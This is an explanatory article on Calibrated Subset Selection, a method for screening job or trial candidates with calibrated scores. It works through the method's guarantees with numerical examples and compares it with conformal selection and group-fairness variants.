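# Wang, Joachims and Gomez Rodriguez on screening candidates with Calibrated Subset Selection

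## What a calibrated score can and cannot promise about a shortlist

Screening is the early stage of a selection process, which narrows a large pool of candidates to a few so that only the most promising get the costly assessment. Software increasingly does this work, usually by scoring each candidate and passing on those who score high enough. Lequn Wang and Thorsten Joachims of Cornell University and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems published *Improving Screening Processes via Calibrated Subset Selection* at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022. They asked what such a procedure can guarantee to the people who receive the shortlist, whatever model produced the scores. Their examples include finding patients for a medical trial in a database of health records and choosing whom to invite to apply for a job.

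An employer with 100 applicants for one post cannot interview them all and would like about five suitable people among those it does interview. The applicants it screens together are the pool, of size m = 100. Those it interviews are the shortlist, and k = 5 is the number of qualified people it wants on that list. Each applicant has recorded features, x, and a label, y, which is 1 if the person is qualified and 0 otherwise. Nobody knows the labels during screening. In practice the label is a stand-in for suitability, and Wang and colleagues warn that a careless choice of stand-in can perpetuate old biases. A screening model turns the features into a quality score f(x) between 0 and 1.

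A score is calibrated if, among candidates who receive the score a, a fraction a are qualified. Gopalan and Hu's (2025) survey, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, illustrates this with weather forecasts. On the days when a calibrated forecast gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains 60% of the time. Another calibrated forecast might give a 30% chance for one of those days. The two forecasts do not conflict, because each percentage is an average over a different set of days.

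Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, prove that a score is perfectly calibrated if and only if candidates can be divided into groups so that each candidate's score equals the true rate of qualified people in their group. The groups can be as fine as one for each combination of features, which makes the score the true probability for each kind of candidate, or as coarse as a single group for everybody, which makes it the overall rate. If 19% of all applicants are qualified, a score of 0.19 for everyone is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in choosing between them. As Höltgen (2026) puts it in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, calibration gives the number of events that will occur but not which ones.

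The employer wants the smallest shortlist that contains at least k qualified people in expectation. How strong that guarantee is depends on what is averaged. Under a per-pool guarantee, the shortlist must reach k for each particular set of 100 applicants, averaging only over the uncertainty about who among them is qualified. An average guarantee also averages over all the pools that could arise. If k is 5, a rule that shortlists ten qualified people in half of all pools and none in the other half satisfies the average guarantee.

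### Screening with the true probabilities

What Wang and colleagues call the omniscient classifier gives the true probability p(x) that an applicant with features x is qualified. Their Theorem 3.1 describes the optimal shortlist for each pool if the employer had one. The employer ranks the applicants by p(x) and adds up the probabilities from the top until the sum reaches k. The probability of the last applicant added is the cut-off. Applicants above it are shortlisted, those below it are not, and those exactly at it enter a lottery, with odds that make the expected number of qualified people on the shortlist exactly k.

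For instance, suppose the shortlist must contain five qualified people in expectation, and that of 100 applicants, four have a 0.8 probability of being qualified, six have 0.5 and ninety have 0.1. The top four contribute 3.2 qualified people in expectation. The remaining 1.8 must come from the next six, so each of them gets a place with probability 0.6. The shortlist then has 4 + 3.6 = 7.6 people on average. No shortlist with a smaller average size reaches the target, because each person adds their own probability to the expected number of qualified people, and this rule selects the people with the highest probabilities first. A stronger pool raises the cut-off and shortens the list. If the probabilities of all 100 applicants add up to less than five, no shortlist can reach the target.

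This is still a statement about expectations. If every applicant has a 0.05 probability of being qualified, the best shortlist is the whole pool, and it has a 44% chance of containing fewer than five qualified people.

"Omniscient" is also a relative term, because the probability p(x) depends on what the application form records. Adding a question to the form would change the probability. Höltgen discusses Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The figure presumably came from data on women with a particular gene mutation, and doctors who grouped women differently could have arrived at another number.

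### Why nobody can vouch for those probabilities

Wang and colleagues write that, without assumptions about how candidates are distributed, finding p(x) from data is impossible, "even asymptotically". They cite Gupta and colleagues and Barber's *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020). Barber studied distribution-free intervals for p(x), computed from n past cases. Such intervals must contain the true value with, say, 90% probability whatever the distribution of candidates, provided that past and future cases are independent draws from it.

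Barber proved that if no exact combination of features has a positive probability of recurring, any such interval must also contain the label, which is 0 or 1, with 90% probability. The interval is therefore wide, and more data do not narrow it beyond a certain point. By Barber's formula, its average width is at least 0.9 when every candidate's true probability is 0.5. When that probability is 0.05, the average width is at least 0.25, which is still too wide to distinguish a hopeless applicant from a fairly promising one.

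The reason, as Lee and Barber (2021) explain in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, is that the data contain each combination of features at most once. If the one past applicant with a given profile turned out to be qualified, people with that profile could have an even chance of being qualified, or they could always be qualified. Lee and Barber also found that the intervals can shrink as data accumulate if the number of profiles that make up most of the population is well below the square of the sample size. This condition holds for ten thousand past applicants who each answered ten yes-or-no questions, because there are at most 1,024 profiles and the square of the sample size is 100 million, but it does not hold for applicants who each send in a free-text CV.

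The words "even asymptotically" are too strong if they mean that no method ever gets near the truth. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) recounts Stone's 1977 result that methods that average over similar past cases approach the lowest achievable error for every distribution. In general, though, no method can have a bound on how fast its error approaches that minimum. An employer with a large archive may therefore have excellent estimates of p(x) but no way to know this without making assumptions. Wang and colleagues' conclusion still holds for the kind of guarantee they want, which is one at a finite sample size.

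### Two pools with identical scores

Proposition 3.2 uses a counterexample with two types of candidate to show that a calibrated score cannot always replace the true probabilities. Everyone of type a is qualified, and people of type b are qualified with probability k/m, here 5%. A perfectly calibrated score that gives the two types different numbers must give them their true probabilities, 1 and 0.05. The only other perfectly calibrated score gives everyone the overall rate, which is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145 if one candidate in ten is of type a.

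Now take one pool made up entirely of type a and another made up entirely of type b. In the all-a pool the best shortlist has 5 people, any five. In the all-b pool it has all 100. Yet the scores are the same in both, 0.145 a hundred times over, so any rule that works from the scores alone shortlists the same number of people on average in each. Call that number c. Its distance from 5 and its distance from 100 add up to at least 95:

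|c − 5| + |c − 100| ≥ 95

So in one of the two pools the shortlist is off by at least 47.5 people, or (m − k)/2 in general.

The shortlist also contains the wrong number of qualified people in at least one pool. It has c of them in the all-a pool and 0.05c in the all-b pool, but the optimum is 5 in both. By the same argument, Wang and colleagues show that the error is at least (k/2)(1 − k/m), or about 2.4 people, in one of the pools. That bound is loose, because even the best compromise, a shortlist of about 9.5 people, has 4.5 qualified people too many in the all-a pool and 4.5 too few in the all-b pool.

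Shortlisting everybody does meet the minimum of five in both pools, since the all-a pool then yields 100 qualified people and the all-b pool yields 5 on average. The employer can therefore have its minimum in every pool but not optimality, meaning the smallest shortlist that meets the minimum. Because 0.05c reaches 5 only when c is 100, the employer has to interview all 100 applicants, so the rule screens nobody out.

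The example isolates what calibration does not guarantee. It doesn't depend on p(x) being hard to learn, since with only two types, a modest set of past cases would reveal the true probability for each. If one candidate in ten is of type a and each pool is a random draw, an all-b pool of 100 would occur only about once in 38,000 draws, and an all-a pool practically never. According to the abstract, specific pools "always exist" for a perfectly calibrated classifier. The proposition establishes this for one constructed distribution, as a worst case, and doesn't show how often a real employer would meet such a pool.

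### An optimal cut-off on average

Calibration is enough for a guarantee that holds on average over pools, because the scores of the people on a shortlist then add up to the expected number of qualified people on it. Theorem 4.1 gives a rule for a perfectly calibrated score with a finite number of values. If a share ρ of all candidates receives the score μ, a pool of m candidates contains mρ of them on average, and mρμ of those are qualified. The cut-off is the score at which these contributions, added up from the highest score down, reach k. Candidates exactly at the cut-off are again chosen by lottery. Wang and colleagues prove that no other rule based on the same scores reaches k on average with a shorter expected shortlist.

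A calibrated score might give 10% of candidates a value of 0.6, 20% a value of 0.3 and 70% a value of 0.1. An average pool of 100 then has ten people at 0.6, six of them qualified. The employer needs only five qualified people, so each of the ten gets a place with probability 5/6, and the shortlist has 8.3 people on average. If the top two groups are merged, the new group covers 30% of candidates and its calibrated score is the weighted average, 0.4. The shortlist now needs 5/0.4 = 12.5 people on average to include five who are qualified. Both scores are perfectly calibrated, but the coarser one requires about four more interviews per post.

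| Calibrated score (share of candidates) | Average shortlist, k = 5 | Average shortlist, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (10%), 0.3 (20%), 0.1 (70%) | 8.3 | 23.3 |
| Top two merged: 0.4 (30%), 0.1 (70%) | 12.5 | 25.0 |
| Bottom two merged: 0.6 (10%), 0.14 (90%) | 8.3 | 37.7 |
| All merged: 0.19 (100%) | 26.3 | 52.6 |

Wang and colleagues say that one calibrated score dominates another if any two candidates with equal scores under the first also have equal scores under the second. The second score therefore only merges groups that the first keeps separate. The dominating score never needs a longer shortlist on average (Corollary 4.3), because an employer can apply any rule for the merged groups to the separate groups too.

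A score that dominates another never gives a longer shortlist, but the two shortlists can be the same length. In the row with the bottom two groups merged, the merger adds no interviews at a target of five, because the whole shortlist comes from the top group. At a target of ten, the employer has to go further down, and the same merger adds more than fourteen interviews. The corollary does not rank many pairs of scores, because neither dominates the other. This can happen when one score groups applicants by education and another by experience.

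In *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers*, Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) dispute that calibration should be the only requirement for a screening score, because a cut-off on a calibrated score can still be unfair to qualified people within a demographic group. They note, however, that these results lend support to requiring only calibration.

The average guarantee has its own drawback. The cut-off in Theorem 4.1 is the same for every pool, so the length and quality of the shortlist depend on who applies. In the three-group example, a pool with twenty candidates at 0.6 produces a shortlist of about 17, with ten qualified people on average, while a pool with five such candidates produces a shortlist of about four, with 2.5 qualified on average. If pools are random draws, about 6% of them have five or fewer candidates at 0.6.

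An employer who trusts the calibration could instead use the moving cut-off of Theorem 3.1 and add up the scores in the current pool until they reach five. The target would then hold on average over all pools with the same set of scores, but shortlists would be somewhat longer overall. This guarantee lies between the other two, and it does not solve the problem in the two-type example, where the employer would shortlist 34 or 35 people from the all-a pool and just as many from the all-b pool.

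All of this assumes perfect calibration, which cannot be achieved from a finite set of past cases. Gupta and colleagues point out that it would require knowing the exact true rate in every group. Even a distribution-free guarantee of approximate calibration requires a score that sorts candidates into separate groups, as binning does. Platt scaling, a common method that passes the raw score through a fitted smooth curve, does not do this. This is why Theorem 4.1 concerns scores with finitely many values. The employer still has to estimate from past cases how large each group is and how many of its members are qualified, and if the estimate is too high, the shortlist will have too few qualified people. Wang and colleagues' algorithm, Calibrated Subset Selection, sets the cut-off with a margin for that error.

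## How Calibrated Subset Selection sets the cut-off

Calibrated Subset Selection (CSS) starts from a score f(x), whatever its source, and n past candidates with known labels. These calibration data must be independent draws from the same distribution as future applicants. The employer also picks α, the risk it will accept that the past cases mislead it. It then takes four steps:

1. Score all n past candidates.
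2. For every possible cut-off t, work out the share of the n cases that are both qualified and at or above t.
3. Take the highest cut-off whose share is at least k/m + ε, where ε = √(ln(2/α)/(2n)).
4. In each future pool, shortlist everyone who scores at or above that cut-off.

The share in step 2 is a share of all past cases, including those below the cut-off. Multiplying this share by m therefore gives an estimate of how many qualified people a shortlist will contain on average, so the target for the share is k/m. If pools vary in size, m is the average size.

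The employer sorts the past candidates from the highest score down and counts the qualified ones. Suppose each pool has 100 candidates, the target is five qualified candidates, α = 0.1 and there are 10,000 past cases. The margin ε is then 0.01224, so the count must reach (0.05 + 0.01224) × 10,000 = 622.4, which rounds up to 623. The cut-off is the score of the 623rd qualified candidate. Without the margin, it would be the score of the 500th. Unlike the optimal rule for calibrated scores, CSS does not select randomly among candidates at the cut-off. It assumes that no two candidates have the same score, which the employer can ensure by adding a tiny random amount to each score.

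### Why the margin covers every cut-off

The employer chooses the cut-off after looking at the data. If the past cases happen to include unusually many qualified people with high scores, high cut-offs look better than they are, and the rule selects the highest one that passes. A margin that is reliable for a cut-off fixed in advance may therefore be unreliable for one chosen this way. The employer also can't bound the error at each cut-off separately and add up the risks because, as Wang and colleagues point out, there are infinitely many cut-offs.

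They use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality instead. It applies to a quantity's cumulative distribution, the curve that gives the share of values at or below each point. With probability at least 1 − α, the curve from n independent draws is nowhere more than ε away from the true curve. Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved this in 1956 with an unspecified constant, and Massart found the best constant in 1990. An employer needs a known constant to calculate ε.

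To apply the inequality, Wang and colleagues multiply each past candidate's label by their score, so an unqualified person gets 0 and a qualified person keeps their score. For any t above zero, the share of products at or above t is then exactly the share of people who are qualified and score at least t. The counts in step 2 therefore all come from the distribution of a single quantity, and with probability 1 − α all the observed shares are within ε of the true shares (Proposition 4.6), including the share at the cut-off the employer picks. If the observed share at that cut-off is at least k/m + ε, the true share is at least k/m, and shortlists contain at least k qualified people on average.

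The 90% in this example refers to the draw of past cases, not to the pools. If the draw is unlucky, the employer's cut-off is too high for every later pool until the employer collects new data.

A promise of at least k qualified people requires a narrower margin than this. Suppose that a cut-off of 0.7 would give exactly five qualified people on average, and that CSS wrongly picks a higher one. Since lowering the cut-off can only add qualified cases to the count, at least 623 qualified past cases must then lie above 0.7 too, where one would expect 500. The chance that a single binomial count, with 10,000 draws at 5%, reaches 623 is less than one in a million. An exact binomial calculation for a 10% risk would require only 529 cases. The wider margin lets an employer study the whole curve, choose any cut-off for any reason and still have a valid lower bound for it.

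| Past cases | Margin ε | Qualified cases needed, no margin | With the CSS margin | With an exact binomial margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0122 | 500 | 623 | 529 |
| 1,000 | 0.0387 | 50 | 89 | 60 |
| 50 | 0.1731 | 3 | 12 | 6 |

With 50 past cases, CSS usually finds no valid cut-off. If 20% of candidates are qualified, the 50 cases include ten qualified people on average, and there is a 71% chance that they include fewer than the required twelve. CSS then cannot guarantee enough qualified people even by shortlisting the whole pool, although a pool of 100 would contain about 20.

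### What a poor score costs

The argument that the shortlist will contain enough qualified people holds for any score, however inaccurate or badly calibrated. Suppose f(x) is random noise and 20% of candidates are qualified. With 10,000 past cases, CSS sets a cut-off that lets through about 31 people in 100, of whom 6.2 on average are qualified. If the score ranked every qualified person above every unqualified one, a shortlist of those 6.2 would be enough. A bad model therefore means more interviews for the employer, but it doesn't lower the promised number of qualified people.

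To show that the shortlist is close to the shortest possible, Wang and colleagues must also assume that the score is monotone, meaning that a higher score never goes with a lower chance of being qualified. If the highest scorers were less often qualified than those just below them, perhaps because the model overrates padded CVs, a rule that skipped the highest scorers could reach the target with fewer people than any single cut-off, which shortlists everyone above it.

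For a monotone score without ties, Proposition 4.9 compares CSS with the best possible cut-off, which yields exactly k qualified people on average. With probability 1 − α, CSS yields at most this many more:

m/n + m√(2 ln(2/α)/n)

For pools of 100, this is about 2.5 qualified people with 10,000 past cases and 7.8 with 1,000. About half is the margin, and the other half allows for the chance that the past cases understate the true share.

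The proposition caps the surplus of qualified people, but the number of extra interviews also depends on what share of the applicants just below the ideal cut-off is qualified. With 10,000 past cases, the typical surplus is 1.2 qualified people. That means six extra interviews if one in five of those applicants is qualified, and 24 if one in twenty is.

The margin is a share of the pool, so it adds more qualified people to the shortlist when the pool is larger. If 1,000 people apply and the employer still wants five who are qualified, the target share drops to 0.005 while ε stays at 0.0122. The shortlist then contains about 17 qualified people on average, more than three times the number requested. Wang and colleagues motivate their work with screening decisions about thousands or millions of candidates. For a small target in pools of that size, CSS would need a far larger archive, because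 halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

### What the average hides

Each applicant in a random pool has the same chance of being both qualified and above the cut-off, so the number of qualified people on the shortlist follows a binomial distribution. If the mean is exactly five in pools of 100, 44% of shortlists have fewer than five qualified people, the same risk as in the earlier pool of applicants with a 0.05 probability each, and 12% have two or fewer. The margin typically raises the mean to 6.2, which still leaves about 25% of shortlists with fewer than five.

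Proposition 4.10 gives a bound for a single pool. With probability at least 1 − α − α₂, where α₂ is the extra risk accepted for the pool at hand, the shortlist contains at least this many qualified people:

k − ⅓ ln(1/α₂) − ⅓ √(ln²(1/α₂) + 18k ln(1/α₂))

If both risks are 0.1, the bound is −0.6 for k = 5, so it promises nothing. For k = 50 it promises 34.

Wang and colleagues suggest that an employer who wants a minimum number of qualified people in each individual pool should set k "slightly larger" than that minimum. Their printed formula for the new k subtracts a square root that it should add. For a minimum of five, their bound requires k to be about 14, nearly three times that minimum. But the bound is loose. Under the binomial distribution, a true mean of eight is enough for at least five qualified people in nine pools out of ten. An employer who cares about each vacancy could therefore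 ask CSS for eight and accept longer shortlists.

### The simulation with US Census data

Wang and colleagues tested CSS on US Census survey data on roughly 3.2 million people. Each record had sixteen features, such as education and marital status, and a label for whether the person was employed. They discarded records at random until about 20% of the rest were "qualified", which left 2.2 million. They drew calibration sets of various sizes from half of these records, along with 10,000 people to train a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. The test pools of 100 came from the other half. The target was five qualified people with α = 0.1.

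Wang, Joachims and Gomez Rodriguez made the model worse in a controlled way by replacing a growing fraction of its scores with random numbers. They ran every method 100 times in each setting and checked whether the average number of qualified people across 1,000 pools per run reached five.

They compared CSS with four other methods:

- **Uniform mass binning** sorts past candidates into bins of equal size by score and fills the shortlist from the top bin down, with a lottery in the last bin it uses. It has a distribution-free guarantee like that of CSS, but subtracts a margin of 2ε for every bin.
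- **Uncalibrated** treats the raw scores as true probabilities and adds them up until they reach five.
- **Platt** does the same after Platt scaling.
- **Isotonic** fits a curve to the number of qualified people above each cut-off and takes the highest cut-off that reaches five, without a margin.

As the noise increased, CSS and uniform mass binning still met the target by producing longer shortlists. They met it in more than the promised 90% of runs, as expected with such a wide margin. The other three methods failed to meet the target. When the amount of calibration data varied, CSS and binning again met the target, and CSS had the shorter shortlists throughout.

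The test is pass or fail, so it does not show how far short the other methods fell. A method with no margin can fail in about half of all runs and still come very close to the target. With 10,000 past cases, the random error in a plain count is typically about 0.2 qualified people, so a method that fails may still average 4.8 instead of five. The simulation is good evidence that a dependable promise needs a margin, but weaker evidence that an employer without one would notice the difference.

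CSS produced shorter shortlists than every version of binning except when the scores were pure noise. Wang and colleagues attribute the exception to binning's lottery, and the formulas support this explanation. With all candidates in one bin and 20% of them qualified, binning lowers the estimated rate by 2ε, to 17.6%, and selects each candidate with probability 0.285, giving an average shortlist of 28.5 people. CSS shortlists 31. When the ranking contains no information, drawing lots among everyone loses nothing, and the error in the estimate shrinks along with the fraction chosen. Even two bins are enough to remove this advantage, because their margins add up.

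### Limiting the share of unqualified people instead

An employer might care more about avoiding interviews with unqualified people than about reaching five qualified ones. Jin and Candès (2022) developed a method for this, now called conformal selection, in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*. It keeps the expected share of unqualified people on the shortlist, the false discovery rate, at or below a chosen level q. Like CSS, it works with any model and needs past cases from the same distribution as the pool.

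Gui, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *ACS*, describe Calibrated Subset Selection as step-by-step screening. The employer ranks the pool and the past cases together by score and removes people from the bottom. After each removal, the employer estimates how many unqualified applicants remain by adding one to the number of unqualified past cases still in the ranking and multiplying by m/(n + 1), where m is the number of applicants in the pool and n is the number of past cases. The employer stops when the estimated share of unqualified people among the remaining applicants is at most q. Suppose 16 of the pool's 100 applicants remain in the ranking, as do 30 unqualified people from the 1,000 past cases. The estimate is 31 × 100/1,001, or 3.1 unqualified applicants. That is 19% of the 16, so with q = 0.2 the employer stops and interviews them.

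CSS counts the qualified past cases above the cut-off, whereas conformal selection counts the unqualified ones. Conformal selection also uses the current pool, so its cut-off varies between pools. But it doesn't guarantee any number of qualified people, and it treats an empty shortlist as having no errors. If even the best group of applicants has only a 60% chance of being qualified, at least 40% of any non-empty shortlist is unqualified on average. With q = 0.2, conformal selection must then leave the shortlist empty in at least half of all pools. CSS would still supply five qualified people on average, though this would take eight or more interviews.

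Jin and Candès write that finite-sample guarantees like theirs "might be difficult to obtain" for the target that Wang and colleagues chose. CSS does have a finite-sample guarantee for the expected number of qualified people, although it can fail with probability α. Jin and Candès also point out that an employer can reverse the labels. Their method then limits the share of qualified people among those it screens out, which protects applicants more than interviewers' time.

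Jin and Candès tried the method on a public recruitment dataset of 215 applicants, with a job offer as the label. Over 100 random splits, the average share of unqualified people among those selected stayed within the limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. At 0.2 and 0.5, the better versions of the method found almost all the qualified applicants. Jin and Candès call the task relatively easy.

Three papers from 2025 extended the method and tested it on recruitment data. The original sets aside some labelled cases for calibration, which leaves fewer for training, a problem when there are only 215. *Leave-One-Out Stable Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a version that uses every labelled case for both training and calibration, and corrects for how much one case could change the model. In 1,000 repetitions on the same 215 people, this version stayed within limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and found more of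 the qualified applicants than the original did.

*Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) deals with applications that arrive one at a time. In the original conformal selection method, the cut-off depends on who else is in the pool, so a new arrival can push someone off the shortlist after the employer has invited them. The new version makes every selection final but lets the employer return to people it passed over. On another public dataset, with 1,500 entries and a limit of 0.2, the share of unqualified people stayed close to the limit. After 200 applicants, the method had found about 80% of the qualified ones, against about 10% for a simple, more cautious correction. Under CSS, new arrivals can't push anyone off the shortlist because the cut-off is fixed before anyone applies.

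Nair, Jin and colleagues (*Diversifying conformal selections*, 2025) prune the shortlist to make it more diverse while keeping the same limit on unqualified people. Using the same 215 applicants, they balanced the shortlist by gender, which they hid from the scoring model. Over 1,000 random splits, the shortlists were more balanced at every limit they tried. Some were also much shorter, which the method allows because it sets no minimum number of qualified people.

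## Qualified candidates from each group

A single cut-off can meet its target and still exclude a whole group. Suppose 80 of the 100 applicants belong to the majority and 20 to a minority, and a fifth of each group is qualified. The model gives 16 majority applicants a score of 0.8 and the other 64 a score of 0.05. It can't distinguish qualified minority applicants from unqualified ones, so it gives all of them 0.2. These scores are calibrated, even within each group. An employer who wants five qualified people from as few interviews as possible takes about six of the applicants at 0.8, all from the majority. No minority applicant gets an interview, although on average four of them are qualified.

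According to *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020), one reason a model may be less accurate for a minority is that it has fewer past cases to learn from, so its estimates of quality vary more. If the employer used these noisy estimates without calibrating them, extreme values would be more common in the minority, and a high cut-off could let in too many of its members. Calibration pulls uncertain estimates towards the group's average, so a high cut-off leaves the group out.

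*Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) treats this as a burden that the model's uncertainty places on a group. If scores are calibrated within a group, they add up to the group's expected number of qualified people, so the employer in the example can work out that it is passing over four qualified people.

### A separate cut-off for each group

Wang and colleagues propose a variant called CSS (Diversity), which runs the algorithm once per group. Each group has its own past cases, target and cut-off, and the final shortlist combines the results. The employer divides the error probability α equally among the groups. With two groups and α = 0.1, each cut-off has at most a 5% risk of being too high, so both guarantees hold at once with at least 90% probability.

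Suppose the employer wants four qualified people from the majority and one from the minority, and has 10,000 past cases, 1,000 of them from the minority.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants per pool | 80 | 20 |
| Target | 4 | 1 |
| Past cases | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Margin ε | 0.0143 | 0.0429 |
| Qualified past cases needed above the cut-off | 579 | 93 |
| Same count without the margin | 450 | 50 |
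| Typical number of qualified people shortlisted | 5.1 | 1.9 |

With two groups, the margins add about two qualified people to the shortlist, compared with 1.2 under a single cut-off. Most of the difference comes from splitting the data, because splitting α between the groups widens each margin by only 11%. The margins add more qualified people as the number of groups grows. With ten groups of equal size and the same 10,000 cases, they would add about five.

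The algorithm takes the targets as given. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues set them so that qualified people had the same chance of being shortlisted in both groups. Targets of four and one give equal chances here, since on average 16 majority and four minority applicants are qualified.

### An interview or a qualified candidate

This variant was modelled on the Rooney rule of the National Football League (NFL), the top league in American football. According to the league's own account, *The Rooney Rule*, the 2003 version required every team with a head coaching vacancy to interview at least one minority candidate. Teams must now interview at least two external candidates who are people of colour or women for head coach, general manager and coordinator posts, but they still decide whom to hire.

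The Rooney rule guarantees a minority candidate an interview for every vacancy but does not require the candidate to be qualified. CSS (Diversity) guarantees qualified candidates, but only on average over many pools. In the example, shortlists contain an average of 1.9 qualified minority applicants, yet about 14% of them contain none. If the score were perfect, only qualified people would be shortlisted, so those 14% would contain no minority applicants at all and would violate even the original Rooney rule.

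An interview also guarantees little if the employer has already decided whom to hire. *‘I don’t want to be the Rooney’* (Rhim, Kahler and Reid, 2026), for which more than 20 coaches spoke to ESPN, reports that coaches consider the Rooney Rule rigged against them. CSS (Diversity) cannot prevent sham interviews either, because it only determines who is on the shortlist.

### Who pays for the uncertainty

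Wang and colleagues argue that their variant shifts the burden of uncertainty from minority candidates to the decision maker, who has to read a longer shortlist. They say this gives the decision maker an economic incentive to build models that work well for every group and to collect more data about minorities.

The example supports the first part of the argument. With a single cut-off and its margin, the employer interviews about 7.8 people, all from the majority. With separate cut-offs, it interviews 6.4 majority applicants and 9.3 minority applicants, or 15.7 in total. Separate cut-offs therefore add 1.9 qualified minority applicants to the shortlist and about eight interviews per post.

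The employer has the right incentive, to collect more data on minority candidates, but it is weak. Another 1,000 minority cases would save 1.3 interviews per post, while another 1,000 majority cases would save less than a tenth of one. If each new label requires one interview, the employer would have to fill about 800 posts before the minority cases saved as many interviews as they took to collect. A model that scored the minority as accurately as the majority would save much more, seven interviews per post.

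An employer can also shorten the list by lowering the minority target from 1 to 0.75, which saves as many interviews as adding 1,000 minority cases and costs nothing. The incentive to collect more minority cases therefore works only if someone holds the employer to its targets.

A group with very few past cases may also get no valid cut-off, as in the earlier example with 50 cases. With 80 past cases from the minority, this would happen about half the time.

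### Lowering accuracy for the minority only

Wang and colleagues tested the variant on the same Census data, with white people as the majority and everyone else as the minority. They replaced a growing fraction of the minority's scores with random numbers and left the majority's scores unchanged. As that fraction grew, plain CSS, which uses one cut-off for everybody, shortlisted more majority candidates and fewer minority candidates. CSS (Diversity) still shortlisted enough qualified people from both groups.

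The three methods without a margin also selected from each group separately but did not reliably find enough qualified people, so separate selection is not sufficient by itself. The results were similar when Wang, Joachims and Gomez Rodriguez varied the number of past cases from each group instead of the accuracy of the scores.

The way they added noise probably contributed to the minority's losses under plain CSS. The random scores averaged 0.2 and exceeded 0.6 less than 3% of the time, so they seldom put anyone above a high cut-off. Noise that often produced high scores could have put more minority candidates on the shortlist, many of them unqualified.

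Groups can also overlap, for example when an employer sets one target for women and another for ethnic minorities. The promised numbers still hold for each group, but the shortlist may be longer than necessary. If the cut-off is 0.5 for women and 0.4 for minorities, a minority woman with a score of 0.45 is shortlisted through the minority list. She then adds to the number of women on the shortlist, although the women's list already meets its target without her. The guarantee of a nearly shortest list therefore applies only when every candidate belongs to exactly one group.

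### The wrong order within a group

Separate cut-offs shortlist enough qualified people from each group, but the people shortlisted may not be the group members most likely to be qualified. Okati and colleagues give an example in which a calibrated score is either 0.7 or 0.8, and the employer shortlists candidates who score 0.8. The women it rejects have a 0.62 probability of being qualified, compared with 0.5 for the women it shortlists. For men, the probability is 1 for those rejected and 0.87 for those shortlisted.

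Ten candidates at each level are enough to produce these numbers. At 0.7 there are eight women, five of them qualified, and two men, both qualified. At 0.8 there are two women, one of them qualified, and eight men, seven of them qualified. The score is calibrated because seven out of ten people are qualified at the lower level and eight out of ten at the higher level. The higher level has a larger qualified share only because it consists mostly of men, who are more often qualified in this example. Within each group, the qualified share is larger at the lower level, a reversal that statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Okati and colleagues point out that such reversals occur in real data when group membership influences both the recorded features and the label.

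A separate cut-off for women doesn't solve the problem. A cut-off of 0.8 shortlists the women with a 0.5 probability of being qualified and rejects those with 0.62, while a cut-off of 0.7 shortlists them all. No cut-off on this score selects only the women who are more likely to be qualified. *Reranking individuals* (2024) proves more generally that cut-offs on a score can match the choices made by cut-offs on the true probabilities only if the score preserves the order of those probabilities within each group. CSS (Diversity) still keeps its guarantee on the number of qualified women, which holds for any score, but its shortlist may be far from the shortest possible.

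Okati and colleagues therefore want scores to be within-group monotone, so that within each group a higher score never goes with a lower chance of being qualified. To repair a score that fails this condition, they merge neighbouring score levels and give everyone in a merged level the weighted average, which keeps the score calibrated. In the example, 0.7 and 0.8 become a single level at 0.75. The more promising women then get only the same chance as the others in a lottery, because they all have the same score.

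Each merger makes the score coarser, so the aim is to keep as many levels as possible. The obvious method is to go up the levels and merge any two neighbours that are in the wrong order for some group. This can merge too much, as one of their examples shows (with their free parameter set to 0.2). Two groups of equal size have these rates of qualified people:

| Score | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
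| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In group 1, the rate falls from the first level to the second, so the obvious method merges those two levels. In group 2, the merged level has a rate of 0.4, which is higher than the top level's 0.2, so the method merges all the levels into one. Merging only the top two levels would have been enough, because the rate would then rise from 0.4 to 0.5 in group 1 and from 0.2 to 0.4 in group 2.

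With 15 levels, there are 16,384 ways to merge neighbours. Rather than try them all, Okati and colleagues use dynamic programming, which builds the best solution from the best solutions to smaller problems. For every possible top block, such as levels 8 to 10, the algorithm takes the solutions already found for the levels below and discards those in which any group's rate would be lower in the new block than in the block beneath it. From the rest, it stores the one with the most blocks. The running time grows with the cube of the number of levels. If levels that are not neighbours could also merge, the new score could reverse the original ranking. The problem would also be NP-hard, so a fast method for all cases is unlikely to exist.

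The repair requires the group membership of past candidates but not of new applicants, because a new applicant's merged score depends only on their original score. CSS (Diversity) requires each applicant's group.

### Why not calibrate within every group?

A stricter requirement is that a score of 0.7 should mean that 70% of people with that score are qualified in every group. This would rule out reversals, and *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026), for example, starts from scores of this kind. But merging levels often cannot produce such scores. Suppose two groups are equally common at every level and one always has the lower rate. Any merged level averages the lower rates for one group and the higher rates for the other, so the gap remains. Okati and colleagues prove that no merger works in this case, even though the original score may already be within-group monotone. An employer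 who is allowed to use group membership could avoid this by calibrating each group separately, but would then give different scores to people whom the model had scored alike.

### How often the order is wrong

Okati and colleagues measured the problem on the Census data, using 100,000 people to train a logistic regression and 50,000 to calibrate it. With 15 score levels, more than 30% of people who were not US citizens were at risk, meaning that some higher level had a lower rate of qualified people within their group than their own level did. Almost no one born in the US was at risk. Across all groups, the share at risk was below 5% with up to ten levels and above 12% with 40, whether the groups were defined by citizenship, race, gender or disability. More levels allow shorter shortlists, so an employer who wants fewer interviews also runs a greater risk of ranking candidates in the wrong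 order.

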